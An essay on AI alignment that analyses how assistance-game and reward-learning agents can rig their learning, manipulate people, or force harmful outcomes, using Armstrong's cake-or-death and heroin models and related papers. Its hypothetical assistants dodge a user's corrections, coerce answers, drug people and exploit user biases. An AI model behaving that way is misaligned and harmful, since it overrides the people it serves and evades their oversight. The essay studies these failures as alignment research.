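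The proof doesn't require the policy to be optimal, so even a foolish or malicious policy can't shift the expected posterior, as long as the posterior is computed with Bayes' rule from the game's own prior and human model. The learning process is also uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. In the illustration, asking moves the probability of "death" to 1 or 0 equally often, and forcing the answer leaves it at one half, so the average is one half either way.

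The two-part design breaks the proof at the cancellation. The probability of the observation appears twice, once as a weight in the average and once in the denominator of Bayes' rule. In a single agent, these are the same number. In the two-part design, the weight comes from the actor's model and the denominator from the estimator's. When the actor forces the answer, its model gives "death" a probability of 1, while the estimator's rule still gives it one half. The expected posterior for "death" is then

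$$1 \times \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

In a comment that Armstrong quotes in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Shah said this mismatch can arise either because the estimator's probabilities are badly calibrated or because the actor has learned something the estimator doesn't know.

Conservation of expected evidence is only part of what Shah needs. The chess agent in the previous section had an unriggable learning process, and it still swapped its reward functions and lost on purpose. The rest of the argument comes from how a single agent values a policy π:

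$$V(\pi) = \sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward under } \theta \mid \pi, \theta]$$

The weights $P_0(\theta)$ come from the prior and do not depend on the policy. One policy can have a higher value than another only if it earns more under at least one θ. An optimal assistant therefore never chooses a policy that does worse than some alternative under every θ that the prior allows. It also gains nothing by relabelling its goals, as the chess agent did, if θ already specifies which side should win. The swap still earns reward under the strange prior that makes the chess agent's process formally uninfluenceable, so it matters that Shah limited his claim to rigging relative to a given prior.

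### Free evidence and costly evidence

A two-part design can have a reason to avoid the truth. A single agent never loses, on average, by learning something for free. "Free" here means that the evidence costs nothing and changes neither the available actions nor their consequences. For one decision with reward $R(a; \theta)$,

$$\sum_o P(o) \max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid o)\, R(a; \theta) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, R(a; \theta)$$

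The left side is the value of deciding after the observation, and the right side is the value of deciding without it. The inequality holds because the assistant can always ignore what it observes and do what it would have done anyway. By conservation of expected evidence, that fallback has the same average value as before. The assistant chooses a different action only when the evidence makes that action look better.

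In Armstrong's original puzzle, an agent can make one cake or three deaths. Each item of the right kind is worth 1, and the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be right. It can ask its programmer which is right without losing any value. The puzzle begins with a "naive" agent, which rates its future actions by its present, evenly mixed goals, so a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it will make each of these half the time, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it can make three deaths for 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that rates each product by what it will know after the answer expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from asking, so it asks. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traced the motive for manipulation to this conflict between learning future values and following current ones.

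An article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment, describes the same mistake in a delivery robot. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants a parcel at home and a 40% chance that he wants it at the office. It always maximises whichever reward function currently seems most likely. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and if he sees the robot going the wrong way, he will correct it. The robot's current goal gives a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel to his home. A route that avoids the restaurant therefore has a value of 1, while a route past it has a value of only 0.6, because there is a 40% chance that the user will divert the robot to the office. The robot would accept a detour that reduced its reward by up to 0.4 to avoid him.

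The article's more principled remedy is to have the robot use a joint probability distribution over the user's preferences and everything it might observe, including in the future. Passing the restaurant then leads to the right address every time and is worth 1, while avoiding it is worth 0.6. The robot would therefore accept a detour to find the user even if it reduced the value by up to 0.4. The article's other remedy is to have the robot learn the user's preferences about its own conduct. The user, if asked, would say that the robot shouldn't dodge his corrections, and the robot can learn to follow that as an instruction.

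The "sophisticated" version of Armstrong's puzzle is closer to rigging. The agent now rates products correctly after an answer, but it has already predicted that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its learning rule leaves the goals evenly mixed and it can make three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The rule updates when the agent hears an answer but not when it predicts one, which is the second kind of mismatch on Shah's list. Armstrong's solution was to require that no action change the expected probability that a given goal is correct. A reader commented that the problem seems to disappear if a "possible world" includes what the programmer would say if asked. An assistance game already includes this, because its human model links θ to what the person would say, so an assistant that can predict the answer has already learned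 from it.

Armstrong's *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014) describes a third version, in which the conservation requirement holds and the agent still wants to avoid information. The agent overhears that the true morality is whichever task is harder. This leaves the probabilities of the two goals unchanged, but the agent would have preferred not to hear it. A single agent with a fixed θ has no reason to avoid hearing the remark. The remark is bad news, but the right task would have been just as hard if nobody had mentioned it, and the agent would have known less about which task to do.

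An optimal assistant still won't always ask what the person wants. In the illustration with payoffs of 1 and 10, asking raises the expected reward from 5 to 5.5. If the penalty for asking is more than 0.5, the optimal assistant makes death without asking, even though the person wants cake half the time.

The evidence must also be able to change the decision. Suppose the person's answers are right only 80% of the time. After she says "cake", making cake is worth 0.8, but making death is still worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The assistant would make death whatever she said, so it gains nothing by asking. It will make cake when she says "cake" only if her answers are right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%.

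The assistant can also choose among sources of evidence, and its choice may look unfair to the person. Suppose a proper question reduces the payoff by 0.4, but the assistant can instead put up a notice, with no such reduction, saying that it will make death unless somebody objects. Of the people who want cake, 40% object. Nobody objects 80% of the time, and the probability of "death" then rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If somebody objects, it falls to 0. The average is still 0.5, so this isn't rigging. Conservation of expected evidence constrains only the average posterior, so the evidence can still usually move the assistant towards the product with the higher payoff. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.2 with the notice and 5.5 − 0.4 = 5.1 with the proper question. The optimal assistant therefore puts up the notice, and 60% of the people who wanted cake get death.

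### The 2016 exchange

Four years before Shah's comments, Armstrong (2016) claimed in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that CIRL would lead to manipulation. He wrote that if the system models the human as perfectly rational and can predict and manipulate her behaviour, it can force her to confirm that some easily maximised reward function is the right one. He expected the same pressure on a system with many models of human rationality, because it would manipulate how it updates those models. He called such learning "biased". *Rigged reward learning* explains that "rigging" later replaced the term because "bias" had too many other meanings.

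Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he didn't know of any implementation of CIRL that would behave this way. In the usual approach, the person's values are hidden facts that exist before the agent first acts, and what she says is a consequence of them, so conservation of expected evidence holds for any sequence of actions.

Armstrong replied with the example of a delivery robot that uses less energy on trips to the home. If the designers define the correct goal as whatever the human says when asked, the robot will force the human to say "home". He added that most proposals for value learning don't put the values beyond the agent's influence, and that he hadn't yet seen a decent Bayesian approach.

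Christiano then argued that even a badly mistaken Bayesian agent has no motive to force answers. Suppose its model wrongly assumes that anyone who says she likes death really does. Suppose also that the agent could easily make her say it. If the agent learns from the forced statement, its model must leave out the effect of its action on what she says. But then the agent doesn't expect the action to change her answer, so it has no reason to take it. Christiano wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

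He named two exceptions. A designer might directly specify how the agent should update on each observation, rather than a model of how preferences produce behaviour. Or the designer might specify a model in which the user's preferences result from the agent's actions. He doubted that anyone would do either.

The numbers from the illustration support Christiano's argument, but they also show that an agent with no motive to mislead itself can still do so and cause harm. An agent that believes forced answers are truthful expects to hear "death" half the time, whether it forces an answer or asks. It calculates that both options are worth 5.5, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid force. If forcing an answer is slightly quicker than asking, the agent will do it, and each time it will hear "death" and become certain that the person wants death.

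Another commenter, jessicata, made the disagreement more precise with a numerical example. A person has a 40% chance of liking a drug, and taking it is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. She says afterwards whether she likes it, and in the model she is right 80% of the time. Giving her the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the agent would get the same information from her without giving it, so it doesn't give her the drug.

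The commenter then reconstructed the kind of agent that Armstrong seemed to have in mind. It has one model, $P$, that accurately predicts what the person will say, and another, $Q$, that interprets her words as evidence about her preferences. If $x$ is what she says and $U_\theta(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to a person with preferences θ, the agent's score for the action is, in simplified form,

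$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a) \sum_\theta Q(\theta \mid x, a)\, U_\theta(a)$$

Suppose $P$ correctly predicts that anyone who takes the drug will say she likes it. The agent uses $Q$ to interpret those words, raising its probability that she likes the drug from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. It therefore gives the drug a score of about 2.3 and administers it. If the agent also used $Q$ to predict her words, it would expect a 44% chance that she says she likes the drug, giving a score of about 2.3, and a 56% chance that she says she dislikes it, giving a score of about −3.6. The weighted average is again −1. The agent gives her the drug only because it predicts her words with one model and interprets them with another, as in Shah's two-part design. According to jessicata, this agent is inconsistent with the literature on inverse reinforcement learning and CIRL, and nobody had proposed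 it as a good way to learn human values.

Armstrong replied that he meant an agent whose model treats every human action as optimal, and which explains whatever people do by attributing suitable preferences to them. If people ask for more of a drug after being forced to take it, the agent concludes that they like the drug in those circumstances. He gave the example of a person who says at gunpoint that she is perfectly happy. A sensible model would treat this as a lie, but a model that assumes rationality implies that she enjoys being threatened. Armstrong conceded that the agent cannot influence her preferences under its own assumptions, but said its behaviour would still look like influence to anyone with better assumptions.

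Christiano's argument holds on its own terms, because an agent that predicts and updates with one model can't expect to gain by forcing an answer merely to change its own beliefs. His doubt that anyone would build the exceptions is less convincing. His first exception is a system in which a fixed rule turns feedback into a reward estimate and a separate optimiser works against that rule. Shah thought in 2020 that most reward-learning setups could have this problem. Christiano did acknowledge that building a single model with human values inside it looked very hard, and he was sceptical that it was possible.

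### What Armstrong and Shah still disagreed about

Armstrong and Shah discussed some of the same points in their 2020 exchange. Armstrong first objected that the estimator and actor in Shah's two-part design aren't in conflict, because the system's definitions don't classify the manipulated outcome as a mistake. Shah answered that the argument from conservation of expected evidence doesn't require the system to recognise rigging.

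In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong questioned why the estimator should be less well informed than the actor when both belong to one agent. If both learn how people respond to force, neither can mislead the other. The agent may still force an answer, because doing so is optimal under some fixed reward functions. For example, a compound reward function could reward cake if the person has said "cake" and death if she has said "death". Maximising it produces the same behaviour as rigging. Armstrong didn't think such reward functions were far-fetched. A patient may want an operation only if she has consented to it, and an assistant that knows the operation would help her then has a reason to persuade her to consent.

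The same example shows how probable the compound reward must be under the prior before it changes the optimal policy. Suppose the prior gives probability $p$ to the compound reward, with the same payoffs of 1 and 10, and splits the rest evenly between plain cake and plain death. If asked, a person with the compound reward is equally likely to give either answer. Asking is still worth 5.5. Forcing the answer "death" and then making death is worth 10 under the compound reward and 5 on average under the other two, for an expected value of $5 + 5p$. For any $p$ above 0.1, the optimal single agent forces the answer. Its posterior doesn't change, because a forced answer carries no information. The agent forces the answer because a forced "death" makes death valuable under the compound reward.

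Shah agreed that this is a problem but classed it as a bad reward function rather than a rigged learning process. Armstrong added a note to the post saying he had misunderstood Shah's point. In the comments, he accepted that no rigging occurs if the prior and the updates concern things the AI cannot influence, but he warned that many procedures only appear to meet this condition. For example, a procedure might start with even odds on cake and death and then update according to what the programmer says. This procedure has a prior and an update rule, but an agent that can influence the programmer can rig it. This is Christiano's first exception again, because the designer has specified how to respond to an answer without modelling what causes it. A designer who wants Shah's guarantee has to check that the update rule follows from a model in which θ is fixed.

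In the same comments, Shah said he was not arguing that "if you write down an assistance game you automatically get safety", and he agreed that updating a distribution over reward functions has many unsolved problems. He thought that considering every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational would be very strange and probably unsafe. He also granted that assistance games are far from able to handle people who acquire new preferences. If the prior or the human model is wrong, an optimal policy can still learn the wrong reward and then pursue it.

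## The heroin model: harm from a wrong model of the human

An assistant can treat the reward as a fixed fact, update its beliefs about it correctly, and still force heroin on someone who doesn't want it. Stuart Armstrong's post *Heroin model* shows this with a small example, in which the assistant goes wrong because it assumes that people are rational. Armstrong wrote the post after a conversation convinced him that people had misunderstood his earlier claims about manipulation.

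### Two actions, five reactions and 25 rewards

The assistant can either force a person to take heroin or refrain. The person then strongly seeks out heroin (++), seeks it out (+), is indifferent to it (0), avoids it (−) or strongly avoids it (−−). Her reaction has a negligible effect on the reward, but it reveals what she wants.

Under a simple reward, the human has one attitude to heroin, whatever the assistant has done. Under a compound reward, she has one attitude if the assistant forces the drug on her and another if it refrains. For example, $R_{++,-}$ describes someone who strongly wants heroin if the assistant has forced it on her and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. There are 25 such pairs of attitudes. The two attitudes are the same in five of them, which leaves 20 compound rewards.

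| Reward | Value if the assistant forces heroin | Value if it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{++}$ | 2 | −2 |
| $R_{+}$ | 1 | −1 |
| $R_{0}$ | 0 | 0 |
| $R_{-}$ | −1 | 1 |
| $R_{--}$ | −2 | 2 |
| $R_{++,-}$ (compound) | 2 | 1 |

The human model is the simplest one available and assumes that the person is rational. Someone with $R_{++,-}$ will therefore always strongly seek heroin after the assistant forces it on her and mildly avoid it if the assistant doesn't.

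Armstrong gives the assistant a sensible prior. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to $R_{-}$ and 0.45 to $R_{--}$, and the remaining 0.1 covers everything else. Even if that 0.1 all went to $R_{++}$, the reward most favourable to heroin, forcing the drug would look bad:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{force}] < 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{refrain}] > 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15$$

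So the assistant refrains.

In the second version of the story, the assistant learns how people behave before it acts. It correctly learns that a person who has had heroin forced on her will desperately seek more, and that a person who hasn't will moderately avoid it. If people are rational, only one of the 25 rewards, $R_{++,-}$, fits both facts. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and refraining is worth 1, so the assistant forces it.

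### Why better prediction made it worse

Suppose the prior spreads the remaining 0.1 probability evenly over the other 23 rewards.

| What the assistant knows about people | Value of forcing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| Those it leaves alone avoid heroin | −0.95 | 1 |
| Those it forces crave heroin | 2 | 0 |
| Both facts | 2 | 1 |

The assistant does harm only because it has learned that people on heroin crave the drug. If it had studied only people who were not on heroin, it would have behaved well.

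Armstrong attributes the harm to a wrong model of the human. Forced heroin overrides what the person wants, so in a correct model she craves the drug afterwards whichever reward she started with. Her craving is therefore no evidence about that original reward, and only the second row of the table applies. An assistant with the correct human model and both facts would not force heroin on her.

According to its own model, the assistant does not rig anything, as Shah's claim requires. That model gives only about a 2% chance that a person will crave heroin after being forced to take it, and the assistant's expected posterior equals its prior. Someone with the correct model knows that the chance is 100% and can predict which way the posterior will move. To that observer, the assistant appears to be changing what the person wants into something easier to supply.

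More data won't reveal the mistake, because any behaviour fits the assumption that people are rational if the assistant attributes complicated enough rewards to them. Its predictions of what people do were never the problem, so they give it no reason to doubt its model, even though in this example it was safer when it predicted people less well.

Some commenters on the post thought Armstrong had described the problem badly. One argued that heroin changes what people want, so giving it to someone is like replacing her with another being whose wishes are easier to satisfy, and that her rationality is irrelevant. Armstrong answered that "heroin replaces the reward" and "people have a compound reward where heroin is concerned" predict exactly the same behaviour, so something other than observation has to decide between them. Another commenter kept the structure of the model but replaced the heroin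 with a single sock, which the assistant gives to a person who then goes looking for another one. Few people would object to this assistant, although the pattern in the data is the same.

### The constant that behaviour does not reveal

A more damaging objection in the comments on *Heroin model* concerns the values in the table. The compound reward "$R_1$ if the assistant gives heroin, otherwise $R_2$" predicts the same behaviour as "$R_1 - 1000$ if the assistant gives heroin, otherwise $R_2$". The person doesn't decide whether the assistant gives her heroin. She makes all her choices afterwards, when she is already on one branch, and subtracting 1,000 from everything on that branch doesn't change which choice is best there. But an assistant that believes the first reward may force the drug on her, while one that believes the second won't.

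Because both rewards fit the data equally well, no observation can change their relative probability. If the assistant gives probability $q$ to the version with 1,000 subtracted and the rest to $R_{++,-}$, forcing heroin is worth $2 - 1000q$. It will refrain whenever $q$ is above one in a thousand. Armstrong's assistant forces the drug because his list of 25 rewards includes no such versions. The commenter concluded that the model doesn't determine what the assistant does.

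Armstrong accepted that reward functions must be put on a common scale before anyone can compare them, and asked whether one procedure could also do the same for the two branches of a compound reward. The commenter suggested looking at what people try to bring about. Suppose giving heroin also causes an event X, which the person can influence, and her reward is "$R_1$ if X happens, otherwise $R_2$". If she is rational, she will try to make X happen if she is better off with it, and try to prevent it if she is better off without it. If she does neither, the assistant should conclude that the branches are about equally good, so it has no reason to influence X either.

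Armstrong had been thinking of a different scale, in which the strength of a person's later behaviour shows how much reward is at stake. An addict pursues heroin harder than anyone else avoids it, which would suggest that the heroin branch has the higher reward. The commenter asked why the pursuit should be evidence of a high reward with heroin and not of a very low one without it. An addict who gets 2 from the next dose and 0 from going without will behave exactly like one who gets 0 from the dose and −2 from going without. The heroin branch is worth 2 in the first case, which is more than the 1 from refraining, but only 0 in the second. Another commenter had described a drug that fits the second case because its only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Armstrong conceded the point.

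Armstrong and the commenter disagreed about what to call the behaviour. The commenter objected to Armstrong's phrase about making preferences easier to satisfy, because an addict might demand twice as much heroin as the assistant can provide. The phrase also suggests that the assistant would make people want the speed of light to exceed 100 metres per second, and nothing in the model leads to that. Armstrong replied that heroin was only the first step. Once the person is addicted, the assistant can offer her a dose for agreeing that her true reward is $r$, for any $r$. If it assumes that she is rational and the offer is short-term, it will conclude that $r$ is her true reward. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have the same problem with constants.

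The objection does defeat the general claim that a wrong human model pushes an assistant towards easy preferences, because the push could go either way, depending on how the prior ranks the two branches. But this offers a designer little reassurance. Whether the assistant drugs people would depend on a feature of the prior that the designer may never have thought about, and watching how people react afterwards wouldn't correct it.

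### Fixed rewards that imitate rigging

Armstrong came back to heroin in 2020, in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. His compound reward for cake or death, which produces the same behaviour as rigging, is one case of a construction that works for every learning process $\rho$. For each history $h$, define

$$R_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

An agent that learns by the process $\rho$ values a policy at the average of this quantity over the histories the policy leads to. But $R_\rho$ is a single, fixed function of the history, so an agent that is certain of $R_\rho$, and therefore has nothing to learn, will have the same optimal policy as the agent that rigs $\rho$. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, another of Armstrong's posts, describes a similar case in a CIRL game, where one action, such as drugging or tricking the human, determines which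 of two rewards she then pursues.

A designer might respond by giving compound rewards a prior probability of zero. Armstrong has two replies. The first is that some compound rewards are reasonable, such as that of a patient who wants an operation only if she has consented to it. Whether an assistant may persuade her depends on what counts as genuine consent and which ways of convincing someone are allowed, which Armstrong calls the fundamental problem. The second is that whether a reward is compound depends only on how it is written, so a rule against compound rewards would not exclude any definite set of rewards. Someone who wants food when hungry and no food when full seems to have a compound reward, but maximising it is equivalent to minimising hunger, which is a simple reward.

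Armstrong also thought real people would lead an assistant with a rational-human model to much stranger rewards than $R_{++,-}$. Someone asked whether she wants heroin will normally say no, but if she is given heroin first, she will normally say yes. Some phrasings of the question reverse the first answer and others reverse the second, though the first is easier to reverse. An assistant that assumes people know their own reward and are communicating it has to find a reward that explains all of this. Armstrong expected that reward to mix up preferences and biases, and to contain so many conditions that some of them would have terrible optimal policies. He added that a Bayesian assistant does worse here than a cruder system, which could ignore whatever people say after somebody has forced a drug on them. The Bayesian assistant has to explain those answers, even if it only knows that people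 would give them and has never seen them do so.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the earlier post, thought this reasoning fitted ordinary inverse reinforcement learning better than an assistance game. In an assistance game, the person chooses her actions partly to inform the assistant. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* also stresses this difference. Steiner wrote that if he knew a second dose of heroin would really maximise the reward, he would try to indicate this to the assistant.

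His point is strong against the original model, where the person can act only after the assistant has chosen. The model could instead give her one turn before that choice. If her reward were $R_{++,-}$, being forced would be worth 2 to her and being left alone 1, so a rational, cooperative person would ask the assistant to force her. If she says "don't give me heroin" instead, $R_{++,-}$ is ruled out, but a version of it with 1,000 subtracted from the heroin branch remains possible. Her warning shows how she compares the two branches, which her later behaviour could not show.

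Armstrong agreed that this makes CIRL slightly safer, but he thought the advantage would disappear with a highly capable assistant. Such an assistant already knows when she would say "don't" and which phrasing would get a "yes" out of her, so it learns nothing new from hearing her answer. Its conclusions about what she wants then depend entirely on the rule it uses to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. If she has already refused heroin, the assistant may have missed its chance to exploit that weakness. But it will have noticed the general pattern that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would want to avoid, and it can look for a case that nobody has discussed yet. To recognise that people don't really want what they endorse under pressure, it would first need a correct account of human preferences, which is what it was supposed to be learning.

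This answer is right that predicted words count as much as spoken ones, but that means a predicted refusal counts against $R_{++,-}$ just as a spoken one does. Steiner's protection holds to the extent that people can foresee a harm and would object to it when asked fairly. It also depends on the designer building a human model that gives those objections more weight than answers given under the influence of a drug.

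### Why the data cannot separate a preference from a bias

We might hope that the assistant could learn the human model along with the reward. Researchers have long known that behaviour leaves some doubt about the reward even when the human model is correct, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. Some of that doubt is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, and observing the person in enough different environments can remove much of the rest.

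*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identified a worse kind of ambiguity. The paper describes a person by a pair, $(p, R)$. $R$ is her reward, and $p$ is her planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all her rationality, mistakes and biases. The paper assumes that the observer already knows her policy $\pi$, which is what she would do in every situation. The observer must still find the pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

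Any reward $R$ is compatible with the human's policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Without some assumption about planners, the observer therefore knows nothing about the reward, and whatever policy it follows on the human's behalf, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

The usual way out of such a difficulty is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they point to three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any:

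- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Applying the planner to the reward in the simplest pair that fits her behaviour gives $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest one. It also takes little code to reverse the reward in the correct pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who is good at getting what she wants from one who is equally good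 at getting the opposite.

The other half of their case is a conjecture, supported by examples, that the pair we would accept as correct is not among the simplest. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and sometimes with themselves, so any particular pair includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. However, a designer would need to have already solved the problem to write that language.

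People manage to work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about preference and rationality that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and think that with a few of them, the rest might be learned from data. One possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his is better, and her call fits either explanation. Seeing her brain calculate the odds from the cards would make the first more plausible, but one would have to know which part of the brain represents the cards.

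An appendix to the paper recasts the heroin model in these terms. The assistant can leave a person alone, or override her so that she pursues some other reward of the assistant's choosing. Her behaviour afterwards can be described in two ways. Either she is still rational and has a "twisted" reward that changes when the assistant overrides her, or her reward is unchanged and her planner no longer serves it. Armstrong and Mindermann base their definition on the second description, so an action overrides a person's reward if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour scores badly on that reward. They admit that this definition has no neutral starting point, so an assistant that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

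The same appendix shows that an assistant doesn't need to be badly wrong about people to do this. Let it give the twisted reward only a small probability $\varepsilon$. Overriding her is then worth

$$\varepsilon\, V_{\text{new}} + (1 - \varepsilon)\, V_{\text{old}}$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is what she achieves by the new reward and $V_{\text{old}}$ is what her new behaviour happens to achieve by the old one. Suppose she would achieve 10 if left alone, and the assistant can find a new reward that pays 20 and whose pursuit still brings 9.9 by the old standard. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, overriding her is worth $0.2 + 9.801 = 10.001$, so the assistant does it. Since it can choose among all possible new rewards, it has a good chance of finding one like this. Leaving the twisted rewards in the prior at a low probability may therefore not be safe, although the objection about constants applies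 here too, because how much the new reward pays is something that behaviour doesn't reveal.

### How much error an inference can stand

If designers have to assume a human model, and every such model is somewhat wrong, it matters how easily small errors spoil the inference. Skalse and Abate (2022) answered this question for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their framework, a learner with unlimited data settles on a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its human model were true. They ask which errors in the model still leave the learner with an acceptable reward, meaning one that has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

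| The learner assumes that the person | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| always chooses optimally | none | none (the ranking isn't guaranteed even without an error) |
| is Boltzmann-rational | any, if she still takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong β only |
| maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus only |

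The result for β is consistent with the office-supplies example, in which changing β from 1 to 0.1 altered the assistant's plan. That assistant sees only one choice, whereas Skalse and Abate's learner sees so many that a wrong β only rescales its estimate of the reward.

The Boltzmann model is clearly the best of the three. It tolerates behavior that is much noisier than the model predicts, and noisy in a different pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common one. Heroin breaks this condition because an addicted person whose true reward is to avoid the drug will most often take it.

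None of the standard models tolerates an error about how much the person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world. Suppose a reward loses half its value to someone if it comes an hour later. Coffee is worth 10 to her, tea 15 and cake 20. She is equally likely to choose coffee now or cake in an hour, since both are worth 10 to her. A learner that assumes a loss of only 10% an hour will estimate that cake is worth about 11. If it can give her tea or cake immediately, it will give her tea, even though she values cake more. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to discounting surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

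Even with a correct model of the human, a learner may infer a reward that doesn't suit a world that works differently from the one where it observed her. Her behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for outcomes that were impossible there, and an assistant may be able to bring those outcomes about.

These are worst-case results, and they allow for every possible reward function. An assistance game has a prior, and Skalse and Abate note that some failures disappear if the true reward is likely to belong to a narrow class and the learner searches only within it. They also leave open whether a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct policies. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), replaced exact equivalence with a measure of distance between rewards. For a very wide class of human models, they found no guarantee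 of accurate inference even when the error in the observed policy, the discount rate or the dynamics was arbitrarily small. A designer therefore can't rule out great harm just by making the model more accurate, though the results don't show that small errors usually cause it.

### Inferring the bias as well

Several researchers have nevertheless built systems that infer a person's biases and reward together. They get round the impossibility result by making a normative assumption, usually that the bias belongs to a known family. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, kept one probability distribution over reward parameters and bias parameters jointly and updated it as the assistant worked. Their assistant gives advice, and the user decides what to do. In their model of the user, she first picks an action $a$ of her own and then switches to the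 recommended action $a'$ with probability

$$P(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (Q(a') - Q(a))}}$$

where $Q$ is the value she sees in each action, which her bias may distort.

In one of two tests, simulated users chose sights for a day trip from 100 possibilities. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. A user who turns down a distant museum may dislike museums or may be anchored. The assistant can distinguish the two because its model of anchoring rules out only distant sights, while a user who dislikes museums will also turn down nearby ones. Over 75 runs, the advising assistant produced significantly better trips than all the alternatives from the 18th interaction onwards. Versions that assumed every user was anchored, or that none were, did significantly worse than the full version after 11 interactions.

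The other test was a stock-keeping problem, in which users systematically overestimated or underestimated demand. De Peuter and Kaski compared these totals over 20 runs:

| Who makes the decisions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| The user, without help | 123.7 |
| A system that hands control back when unsure | 163.1 |
| A system that watches first, then takes over | 165.6 |
| The user, with advice | 185.5 |
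| A system that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

The system that hands back control represents earlier work on assistance games, and it also inferred biases. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the user's ability to ignore bad suggestions, which is probably the result most relevant to the heroin problem. If its model of the human is wrong, an assistant that can only suggest heroin does far less damage than one that can inject it. The protection is weaker if the bias makes people accept bad advice. The tests used only simulated users and did not cover errors in the model of the user, which De Peuter and Kaski think are unavoidable with real people.

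Later work makes different assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the assumption that people are trying to optimise anything, and trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward. The system came close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. The normative assumption is now in the labels, because somebody must already know the correct reward for each example. That is easy for picking up and placing an object, but much harder when a drug changes a person's answers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for biases that come from limited attention.

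Attention also matters in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), where a robot first collects ordinary demonstrations and then requests more that target particular features. Both sets are modelled with the same reward but separate rationality parameters for each feature, because a person may be careless about a feature until the robot draws attention to it. The designers tuned those parameters with simulated human feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the person follows one policy throughout, and infers the reward of someone who is still learning to pursue it.

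A more accurate human model would stop the assistant from mistaking a craving for a preference, but it would also reveal which of a person's weaknesses the assistant could exploit. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant with a highly accurate model could use the user's biases to weaken her control. In an assistance game, it would have a reason to do so whenever its estimate of her reward was wrong and she was preventing it from acting on that estimate, or whenever the estimate was otherwise right but left out how much she minds being manipulated.

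## When the reward is not one fixed thing: changing preferences and several people

In a 2020 exchange with Rohin Shah, Stuart Armstrong described a person who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and says, correctly, that she wouldn't enjoy them. Her assistant knows that after a few tries they would become her favourite food. It argues mildly until she tries them, and she comes to love them. This seems harmless, but the same description fits heroin. She doesn't want it now but would after a few doses, and the assistant gets her to take the first one.

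Armstrong doubted that we could separate the cases by allowing argument and forbidding force, because a superhumanly capable assistant might find the two almost equivalent. He also did not want an assistant that blocks every change in a person's tastes, since it would have to stop her from learning about strawberries too. He concluded that somebody must build our own judgement of the difference into the rule that links behaviour to preferences. Shah agreed that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the challenge of people learning new preferences.

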